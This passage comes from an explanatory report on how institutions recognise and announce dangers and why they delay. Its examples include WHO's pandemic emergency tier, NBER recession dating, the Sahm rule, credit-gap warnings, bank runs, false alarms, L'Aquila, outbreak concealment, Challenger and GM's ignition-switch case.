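In June 2024 WHO's member states added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, to the Regulations. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets, or is at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: it is spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The emergency must also require rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

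The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries, but they do not bind states that rejected them, including the United States. WHO has not yet declared a pandemic emergency. Tedros ruled one out when he declared the Ituri outbreak a PHEIC, and again after the committee's August meeting, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

The new pandemic emergency tier could make a PHEIC easier to declare. A Director-General can now declare a PHEIC while making clear that the event is not a pandemic emergency, which may reduce the fear of overreacting. Tedros did this in 2026 and took only 12 days, but a single case is not enough to tell whether the new tier made a difference. WHO had declared H1N1 an emergency after 13 days under the old rules, and in 2026 Tedros had other reasons to hurry, including hundreds of suspected cases and two infected travellers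 in a capital city.

Governments might also respond more slowly if they treat a PHEIC as the lesser alarm and wait for a pandemic emergency. They could then lose weeks, as they did in February 2020. But the new definition covers a high risk of wide spread and overwhelmed hospitals, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before these happen. In 2020, that could have brought the stronger warning forward from 11 March, though only if Tedros and his committee had been willing to act on the risk.

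The Covid-19 committee had asked for an intermediate alert below a PHEIC. Countries discussed this idea and a separate category for regional emergencies during the negotiations, but adopted neither. A lower tier would have addressed the hesitation over Kivu and the January 2020 vote more directly, because it would have given members something to recommend when they accepted that the danger was serious but doubted that it met all three criteria.

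Africa already has a regional body that can declare health emergencies, the African Union's Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention. It declared mpox a continental emergency on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO declared its PHEIC. By then the new variant had been spreading for about 11 months, so having a second body did not produce an early warning.

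## How recessions and financial crises are recognised

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions, and the US government uses its dates. The committee's economists can take their time because warning people is not their job. Banking crises have no equivalent committee. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) watch for them, but an official who warns of a crisis in public may help to start it.

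### How the committee dates a recession

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee identifies the peak, the month when activity was highest before it fell, and later the trough, the month when it was lowest. It mainly uses six monthly series: personal income excluding government transfers, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, industrial production, and two measures of employment. The committee gives these no fixed weights, so it has to use judgement when they conflict.

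The committee waits partly because statisticians revise their first figures. Many countries define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. By that rule, early figures indicated a recession in Britain in 2011–12, but revised figures in June 2013 showed there had not been one. Jeffrey Frankel, a committee member, recalls in The Jordan Times' *What's in a recession?* (2020) that when the committee announced a US recession in December 2008, official figures still showed GDP higher in the first half of that year than at the end of 2007. The two-quarter rule would not have identified the recession for another year and a half.

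The committee also waits until the decline is deep enough that it would still count as a recession if activity began to recover immediately. It has never changed an announced date.

| Peak | Announced | Lag in months | Trough | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
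| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

Frankel gives an average lag of 11.7 months for the ten turning points before 2020 (the whole months in the table average 11.6). The committee took only four months to announce the peak of February 2020 because the collapse was so sudden and severe. On average, it has taken 15 months to announce a trough and seven to announce a peak. Twice, in 1991 and 2020, the recession had already ended when the committee announced that it had begun.

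Most of this is decision lag, since the main monthly figures come out within weeks. But counting from the peak overstates the delay, because part of it is the time it takes for a downturn to meet the definition of a recession. In the month after a peak, activity has barely fallen, and nobody can yet know that the fall will last more than a few months.

### A historical record and an alarm

Frankel writes that the committee's priority is to be definitive, and that plenty of other people try to spot recessions as they happen. Its announcements form a historical record, so an error would mislead researchers for decades, whereas a delay does them little harm. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) points out that policymakers cannot wait for an official date because the recession may be over by then.

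On 13 February 2008, the US president signed a law that provided for payments to most taxpayers, more than nine months before the National Bureau of Economic Research's Business Cycle Dating Committee announced the recession. The committee's 12-month lag therefore does not show how quickly the government responded.

The committee can also act quickly when the evidence is clear. Romer and Romer recount in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019) that the committee announced a peak in June 1980 without waiting for second-quarter output figures, because so many monthly series had fallen.

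### Faster rules and their errors

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed the best-known alarm in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*. Her aim was a trigger rule that would send money to households early in a recession without Congress having to design a new programme each time. Let *ū*(*t*) be the average unemployment rate over the three months ending in month *t*. The rule signals a recession when

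*ū*(*t*) − (the lowest *ū* in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

Averaging the unemployment rate over three months smooths out random jumps. Comparing the average with its recent low, instead of a fixed level, allows for slow changes in what counts as normal. Government statisticians publish the rate early the next month and revise it little, so the rule avoids the longer delays and larger revisions that affect GDP.

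More elaborate models do not always beat such a simple rule. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025) reviews how several did in 2008. One model based on interest rates gave a 50% chance of recession in April 2007, but only 0.1% in August 2008, eight months into the recession. Two respected statistical models signalled the recession in January 2009, a month after the NBER committee announced it.

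Michaillat's own method combines unemployment with job vacancies, which fall as unemployment rises in a recession. He built 95,832 indicators from the two series and kept those that could identify every past recession without a false alarm. He then gave each remaining indicator two thresholds. The lower one is the highest value the indicator has reached without a recession, and the upper one is the highest value that would still have detected every past recession. The probability of a recession rises from 0 to 100% as the indicator moves from the lower threshold to the upper one.

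He tested the method as if he had been using it since 1978, with only the data up to each date. The table compares the results with the dates on which Sahm's rule would have signalled a recession, based on the figures available at the time. Her study came out before the 2020 recession.

| First month of recession | Sahm rule | Michaillat, first warning | Michaillat, 100% probability | NBER announcement |
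|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | April 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | November 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| April 2001 | June 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | – | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
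| No recession | July 2024 | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

Michaillat's first warnings came on average 1.2 months after a recession started. With his method, the recession probability took 4.8 months to reach 100%, not much less than the committee's 6.3 months (he counts from the month after the peak). This suggests that most of the committee's delay comes from waiting until it is nearly certain. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Michaillat knew the whole history when he designed it.

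### The false signal of 2024

In the three months to July 2024, US unemployment averaged 4.13%, 0.53 points above its low of the previous year and enough for the Sahm rule to signal a recession. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Sahm said the same day that she was not concerned the economy was in recession. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* pointed out that the rule describes a pattern in a few past recessions and has no theory behind it. GDP had just grown at an annual rate of 2.8%.

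The date of the signal depended on rounding. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) calculated that with unrounded unemployment rates the July figure was 0.49, just under the threshold, and the rule triggered only in August, at 0.54. The paper's own indicator, which also uses vacancies, was also 0.54 in August. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, that gave a recession probability of (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 48%. No recession followed, although the paper's rule had a perfect record back to 1929.

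Anyone who searches through enough rules will find some that fit the past. Michaillat found 1,521 classifiers with a perfect record up to 2021, but only 1,028 were still perfect once he included the slowdown of 2023–24, and none of those 1,028 uses unemployment alone. The same caution applies to *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026), which found 137,457 classifiers that use GDP as first announced to identify all 12 American recessions from 1947 to 2021. A rule that works in one country may also fail in another. The Sahm rule caught only four of Japan's 11 recessions, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026).

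A false signal matters more when it triggers an action. Under Sahm's proposal, the government would have sent households 0.7% of GDP in 2024, or about $200 billion, while the economy was growing. She also offered a weaker version, in which the trigger would only start a vote in Congress, so that policymakers would not appear inactive. A vote could also filter out some false alarms, but it would add delay in real recessions.

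The rules may also disagree because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reported that the Sahm rule was below its trigger. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) put GDP growth at 4.2% a year but noted that employment was lagging behind output. A loss of jobs while output grew might not count as a recession under NBER's definition. Romer and Romer, who both sat on the committee, have suggested defining recessions by unused workers and capacity instead, which would change the threshold.

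### The credit gap as a crisis warning

Rules like Sahm's are designed to identify a downturn that has already begun. Warnings of banking crises have to come years before the crisis, because banks need time to build up capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, favours the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares borrowing by households and companies, as a share of GDP, with its long-run trend. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found it to be the best of the indicators they tested for deciding when banks should build up extra capital.

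The trend comes from a Hodrick–Prescott filter. If *y*ₜ is the ratio of credit to GDP in quarter *t*, the filter picks the trend values *τ*ₜ that minimise

Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. A larger *λ* gives a smoother trend. Economists usually set it at 1,600 for quarterly data, but the BIS uses 400,000 because credit booms last much longer than ordinary business cycles. The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

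Suppose a country has $15 trillion of credit and a GDP of $10 trillion. Its credit-to-GDP ratio is 150%, and if the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points. Under Basel III, the international banking rules, regulators use this gap as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. The guide starts at zero at a gap of 2 points and rises in a straight line to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. A gap of 6 points gives (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) × 2.5%, or 1.25%. Regulators may depart from the guide, so it is a weaker commitment than a tsunami centre's criteria.

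The BIS counts a signal as correct if a crisis follows within three years. It sets its danger threshold at the level that gives the fewest false alarms while still catching at least two-thirds of past crises. The BIS's *Early warning indicators* (2016) describes this balance as a ratio of correctly predicted episodes to false alarms.

As with the fever tests, most signals can be false because crises are rare. Suppose a country has a crisis every 25 years, so that 12% of all quarters fall in the three years before one. If the gap is above its threshold in two-thirds of those quarters and in 15% of the others, only about 38% of the quarters with a signal will be followed by a crisis within three years. A regulator might still be right to raise capital requirements after a signal, since extra capital costs far less than a banking collapse.

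The three-year window also affects the score, because the test counts earlier signals as false. CFO quotes the BIS as saying that in several cases the gap gave a signal four, five or more years before a crisis. A bank that heeded those early signals would have been better prepared.

Critics have concentrated on the trend. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. The underlying data had changed little, but each new quarter altered the filter's estimate of the past trend. A long boom also pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash and hide the start of the next boom. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) tested different values of *λ* on almost 150 years of data from 15 countries. The best value was much lower than the one the BIS uses,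 and this result did not depend on the 2008 crisis.

The BIS answered earlier critics in 2014, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. It accepted that many of their criticisms had merit but argued that some misread the indicator's purpose. It said the gap had historically been a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. This reasonably answers Edge and Meisenzahl, because the historical tests used the one-sided trend that a regulator would have seen at the time. It does not settle the point Kauko and Tölö raised five years later, because they also judged the gap by how well it predicted crises.

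Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household debt and cross-border debt were about as informative as total credit in recent decades. To recognise a crisis already under way, Drehmann and colleagues preferred credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, because spreads react at once when banks are in trouble.

### What officials recognised in 2007 and 2008

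The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, so historians can compare what its officials said in private with what they did. The transcripts and public statements show that officials recognised some parts of the crisis more quickly than others.

Officials recognised the strain in lending markets almost immediately. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve, which had named inflation as its main concern two days earlier, was supplying banks with extra cash by 10 August. It cut its main interest rate by half a point on 18 September.

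The Federal Reserve's staff took about three months to recognise the recession, compared with 12 for the NBER committee. At the December 2007 meeting, in the month that the committee later chose as the economy's peak, the staff still forecast that the economy would avoid a recession. On 10 January 2008 the chairman, Ben Bernanke, said publicly that the Federal Reserve was not forecasting one. By the meeting of 18 March, the staff expected output to shrink in the first half of the year.

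Officials were slowest to grasp how badly a banking collapse would damage the economy. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee left its main rate unchanged. Its staff had barely altered their forecast, and several members were still worried about inflation. The committee cut the rate on 8 October. But the Federal Reserve also agreed on 16 September to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG to stop it from failing, so officials had recognised more of the danger than the rate decision suggests.

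The figures available at the time partly explain the slowness, because they showed the economy growing in the first half of 2008, but they explain less of the IMF's record. A 2011 report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007 and that its main message was optimistic. In April 2007 it still expected strong world growth. Its financial stability reports mentioned many of the relevant risks, but in general terms and without estimating the size of potential losses. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in 2005 that new financial products might be making a severe crisis more likely, but his concerns had little influence on its official assessments.

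The evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, but the IMF had evidence of the danger for about two years before the crisis broke.

### How rarely forecasters see a recession coming

The failure of 2008 was typical. Prakash Loungani, an IMF economist, found in 2001 that private forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year ahead. They were still missing about two-thirds by April of the year the recession occurred. In 2018 Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Loungani extended the study to 153 recessions in 63 countries. By April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast had predicted five. Official bodies' forecasts were almost identical.

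These studies define a recession as a calendar year in which GDP falls, and they test the single growth figure that forecasters publish. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a recession will usually still publish a positive figure, since growth is more likely. This partly explains why even honest forecasters predict few recessions a year ahead, and publishing the probability of a recession as well would be more useful. It explains less about the forecasts made in April of the recession year, when some of the downturns had already started. An and colleagues also found that forecasters revise their figures too slowly as bad news arrives, and that they miss strong booms too. A reluctance to change their minds would explain why they miss both recessions and booms, while optimism alone would not explain the missed booms.

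### When a warning can cause the harm

Unlike a tsunami warning, a warning about a bank can cause the event it warns of. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and loans worth $90 million if it holds them until borrowers repay. It can pay everyone in full if it has time. If it has to sell the loans today, however, it gets only 60% of their value, or $54 million. If all the depositors want their money at once, the bank has only $74 million to pay them, and those at the back of the queue lose money. Each depositor can therefore safely wait if the others wait, but is better off withdrawing if the others withdraw. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed formally that both outcomes can be stable, so public news may be enough to start a run on a sound bank.

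This changes the cost-loss rule, which assumes that the probability of harm is the same whether or not anyone gives a warning. Let *p* be the probability that the bank fails if its regulator says nothing, *q* the probability if the regulator gives a public warning, and *s* the share of the damage that people can avoid because of the warning. Even if the warning itself costs nothing, it reduces the expected damage only if

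*q*(1 − *s*) < *p*.

If a bank has a 10% chance of failing and a warning would halve the damage from a failure, the warning does more harm than good once it raises the chance of failure above 20%.

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, told its regulator in August 2007 that it was struggling to borrow. The public learned of this a month later, on 13 September, when the BBC reported that the lender had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued outside its branches the next day and withdrew about £1 billion. The queues ended only after the government guaranteed their savings on 17 September. The authorities had recognised the problem early, so most of the month's delay was disclosure lag.

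A bank that suffers a run after a public warning may already have been unsound. In June 2008 Charles Schumer, a US senator, published a letter questioning the health of the Californian bank IndyMac. Depositors withdrew $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, the bank failed in July, and its regulator blamed the letter. The Treasury's inspector general later concluded that IndyMac failed mainly because it made risky mortgages on a large scale. The letter probably affected when IndyMac failed more than whether it failed, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

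If regulators respond to a high credit gap by making banks hold more capital, and no crisis follows, the warning counts as a false alarm even if the extra capital prevented the crisis.

Officials can disclose bad news more safely when they also offer protection. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress test results showing that ten of the 19 largest US banks needed about $75 billion in new capital between them. The Treasury had already promised to supply whatever the banks could not raise from investors, and no run followed. The worst of the panic had passed by then, so disclosure was easier than it would have been the previous autumn. But the promise also gave depositors less reason to run. Protection of this kind keeps *q* close to *p*, which allows officials to speak sooner.

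## Why institutions stay silent after the evidence reaches them

A bank regulator may stay silent because a warning could bring down the bank. Officials who monitor volcanoes, epidemics and rockets have also stayed silent with the evidence in front of them, even though a warning would not cause the disaster they feared. Giving a warning puts an official's reputation and job at risk. People notice an unnecessary evacuation and know whom to blame, but they rarely notice when an official withholds a warning, because most feared disasters never happen.

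To show that an incentive lengthens the decision lag, researchers need evidence that speaking up had a downside and that this downside made somebody hold back. Evidence of the downside is much easier to find than evidence that it kept anyone silent.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Forecasters worry that people who hear too many false alarms will stop taking shelter. US tornado warnings are a good test of this because about three-quarters are false, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

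In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated 12 to 29% more deaths where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of notice. They did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Some areas may have many false alarms because their tornadoes are hard to see on radar, which could also make those tornadoes deadlier.

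Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a severe storm. They estimated that the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher. They urged caution because they knew of no earlier study that had linked false alarms directly to behaviour.

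Four years later, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such link among 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the margins of error in these surveys allow for a drop of at most about 6% in the odds. The design of the surveys may explain more. Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes, which people may have remembered poorly. Their measure of false alarms was also rough, which can hide a real effect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and a county with only a few warnings can reach 100% by chance.

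In both surveys, residents had little idea how common false alarms were, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop listening because they have counted them. The south-eastern respondents put the share at under 40%, when the true average for their counties was about 87%. People might still remember a wasted hour in the basement without keeping count, but then it is unclear what a forecaster would gain by improving the official ratio. Beliefs about false alarms do not have a consistent effect either. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, while *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 people in Kyushu, Japan, found that such people were less likely to evacuate.

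Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms, though with much lower stakes. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave people points to spend on protection over ten simulated seasons. According to Nautilus, people bought less protection when the forecasts often gave false alarms. When the forecasts often missed bad seasons, people bought more protection whatever the forecast, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of a good season. An institution that stays silent to protect its credibility can therefore lose it through missed alarms.

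In another experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* presents the experiment as the first evidence that false alarms reduce compliance with weather warnings, while Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against the effect. Both readings have some basis, because people decided badly when false alarms were very common, but reducing them modestly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved decisions more.

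The reason for a false alarm probably matters too. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, the dam's warning siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. A crew working on the warning system set off the first alarm by accident. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody following him. A tornado warning is easier to forgive when the storm was dangerous but didn't produce a tornado, and many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed drew this distinction.

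Concern about false alarms has led forecasters to withhold warnings, though researchers still disagree about whether that concern is justified. According to Lim and colleagues, US forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado warnings since 2012. A smaller share of their warnings are now false, but they also warn of a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and lead time affect casualties about equally, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms.

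Officials may also fear that people will respond wrongly to an alarm. During the 2023 wildfires on Maui, officials didn't sound the island's 80 sirens, partly because they thought residents would take them as a signal to head uphill, towards the fire. They sent alerts to phones instead, but many people never received them.

### What a false alarm costs

The volcano La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes. Scientists disagreed in public about whether fresh magma was rising. One report of new volcanic glass in the ash suggested that it was, but the report later proved mistaken. On 15 August the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and kept them away for four to six months. Steam-driven explosions continued, but the feared magmatic eruption never came and nobody died.

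*Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) puts the cost of the 1976 Guadeloupe crisis at about $300 million in 1976 dollars, 90% of it from the evacuation and economic recovery. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that the episode left a lasting distrust of science and that many people still think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

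The decision to evacuate was nevertheless defensible. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) used expert judgements of the signs visible in 1976 to estimate the probability of an eruption. For 31 August, the estimates were a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption. By the cost-loss rule, spending $270 million at a probability of 40% is worthwhile if it would prevent at least $675 million of losses, or about $9,600 per evacuee. In 1902 an eruption on nearby Martinique had killed about 28,000 people. Not every magmatic eruption is that destructive, and the experts already knew how the 1976 crisis had ended. But the evacuation would have been a mistake only if their estimate was far too high.

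The American swine flu campaign of the same year damaged careers as well as trust. In February 1976 scientists found a swine flu virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. They feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate almost the whole population. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, but the virus never spread beyond the base. Officials suspended the campaign after ten weeks because vaccinated people seemed to be about seven times as likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*.

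David Sencer, who had championed the swine flu vaccination campaign as director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), lost his job in 1977. Although he had also helped run the American part of the campaign that eradicated smallpox, Medical Xpress (2011) wrote when he died in 2011 that most people remembered him first for swine flu. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, which he co-wrote, argues that the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed its small apparent risk if the virus had spread. This is right, but officials could have acknowledged the danger without committing to vaccinate everyone, by making the vaccine and storing it until a second outbreak appeared. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, by a virologist who advised the government, recalls his "unyielding position" against stockpiling. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review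 for the new health secretary, criticised officials for not planning points at which to reconsider.

Officials and scientists clearly suffered for both false alarms, but it is less clear that their experience made anyone stay silent later. The best-documented case of officials holding back to avoid a false alarm is Nevado del Ruiz, where this was part of the reason the authorities delayed an evacuation. But American officials ordered another mass vaccination against a swine flu virus in 2009, well aware of what had happened in 1976.

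Even a correct alert can harm the local economy. *The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) summarises a study of house prices, businesses and jobs around three American volcanoes from 1974 to 2016. Raised alert levels had short-term effects on house prices and business in all three areas. The largest losses came in 1982–83 and 1991–97 around California's Long Valley Caldera, which includes the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. There were also longer-term losses, except around Mount St. Helens, perhaps because the volcano attracts tourists.

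The Long Valley losses are hard to attribute to alerts alone. The first period began during a national recession, and the second overlapped with a long slump in Californian house prices, so the result depends on how well the statistical models separated the effect of the alerts from the effects of these downturns. If the alerts did cause losses, homeowners and businesses have a reason to press scientists to keep the alert level low. Scientists may plausibly have given in to such pressure, but the study did not test this.

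### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials who fear a false alarm may go beyond silence and tell the public it is safe. In early 2009 a long series of small earthquakes frightened people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method with no proven record. The authorities accused him of spreading panic. On 31 March a government commission of experts met in the city. The head of the civil protection agency had described the meeting, in a phone call that investigators recorded, as a media operation to calm the public.

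Shortly before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. Seismologists reject this reasoning. Six days later a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that 29 of the victims would have followed a local custom of going outside after a tremor if the experts had not reassured them. In 2014 an appeal court held De Bernardinis, not the scientists, responsible for the false reassurance. It acquitted the scientists and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

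Most series of small earthquakes like the one at L'Aquila end without a large one, so an evacuation would have been hard to justify. Officials could still have said that the risk was low but higher than usual. L'Aquila is one of the few cases with direct evidence of an official's motive, because the call was recorded. The first verdict also gave experts a new reason to stay silent. Luciano Maiani, a physicist who by then led the commission, resigned the next day, saying that its members could not work under such conditions.

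### The penalty for reporting first

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors within days. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in seafood exports and tourism after cholera broke out there in 1991. In 1994, India reported an outbreak of plague in Surat that killed fewer than 60 people. Airlines cancelled flights and several countries stopped importing Indian food, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion or more.

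These penalties can fall on the country that searches hardest for a threat. On 25 November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus. Within two days Britain, the United States and members of the European Union had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it.

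A simple calculation shows when a government might prefer to hide an outbreak. Let *T* be the loss from restrictions if it reports, *A* the value of the outside help it would receive, *d* the chance that outsiders discover the outbreak anyway, and *F* the extra damage from being caught hiding it. Silence is cheaper when

*d*(*T* + *F*) < *T* − *A*.

Suppose reporting an outbreak brings restrictions that cost $1 billion and help worth $200 million, while being caught hiding it brings the same restrictions, no help and an extra $400 million in costs. Hiding the outbreak then saves money on average as long as the chance of discovery is below about 57%. A government that thinks only of money should therefore become more honest as outsiders get better at finding outbreaks.

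There is strong evidence that officials have concealed outbreaks. On 20 April 2003, after a military doctor had contradicted the official figures, the Chinese government raised its count of SARS cases in Beijing from 37 to 339. *The World Health Organization and the Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Good, 2021) cites news reports that police in Wuhan tried to silence doctors in late 2019, and that national officials later told commercial laboratories to destroy their virus samples or hand them over. It also cites a model in which China would have had 66% fewer early cases if it had introduced control measures a week sooner, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks sooner. Earlier disclosure would have achieved these reductions only if control measures had followed immediately.

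Good calls China's reluctance to report in 2003 rational, because governments want to avoid alarming citizens, deterring investors or losing trade. But she suggests that local officials may have caused the first delay in Wuhan because they did not want to tell Beijing. They had more reason to fear their superiors than foreign import bans. The trade losses and the concealment are both well documented, but the claim that one caused the other rests mostly on inference, and South Africa reported even though it knew how much economic harm restrictions could do.

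### How warning signs come to look normal

People can also fail to acknowledge a danger because they have stopped seeing it as one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had first seen damage to these seals in 1981.

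In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to reconstruct the decisions to keep launching the shuttle. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers studied it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. They then treated damage up to that level as normal, so only worse damage would prompt a new debate. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

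Before the Challenger disaster, shuttle managers mistakenly treated each safe return as strong evidence that O-ring damage was tolerable. Seven earlier flights had such damage. Even if it gave each flight a 5% chance of disaster, all seven would return safely about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the rocket contractor Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The discussion had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear relationship between damage and temperature. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights below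 65°F (18°C) but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The people responsible already had this information before the launch, but nobody had put it together.

The commission put more emphasis on poor communication and on the pressure on managers to keep to the launch schedule. Vaughan accepted that the pressure was real but argued that it had shaped what engineers considered normal long before that evening. Her explanation fits five years of decisions better than a single act of recklessness would. But she studied only one disaster, and few people write books about anomalies that an organisation accepted without harm. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes her explanation more convincing. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on most earlier flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam fatally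 damaged the wing.

### When the body that must report is the one to blame

An organisation that has to report its own failure may put off deciding that it has failed. American carmakers must notify the safety regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, so the five days start only when the company reaches that conclusion. An AI company that has to judge whether its own model's behaviour was an incident has the same conflict of interest.

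In a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, General Motors admitted that some of its staff had known by the spring of 2012 that a faulty ignition switch could stop airbags from inflating. The company told the regulator in February 2014, about 20 months later. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulator found a 2008 training presentation that told employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

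This is unusually good evidence because it includes a legal deadline, a measured delay and written instructions to avoid the word that would have triggered the deadline. But fear of blame was only part of the cause. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the company at its board's request, described committees that passed the problem around without anyone taking responsibility, and engineers who for years did not realise that the switch could disable the airbags.

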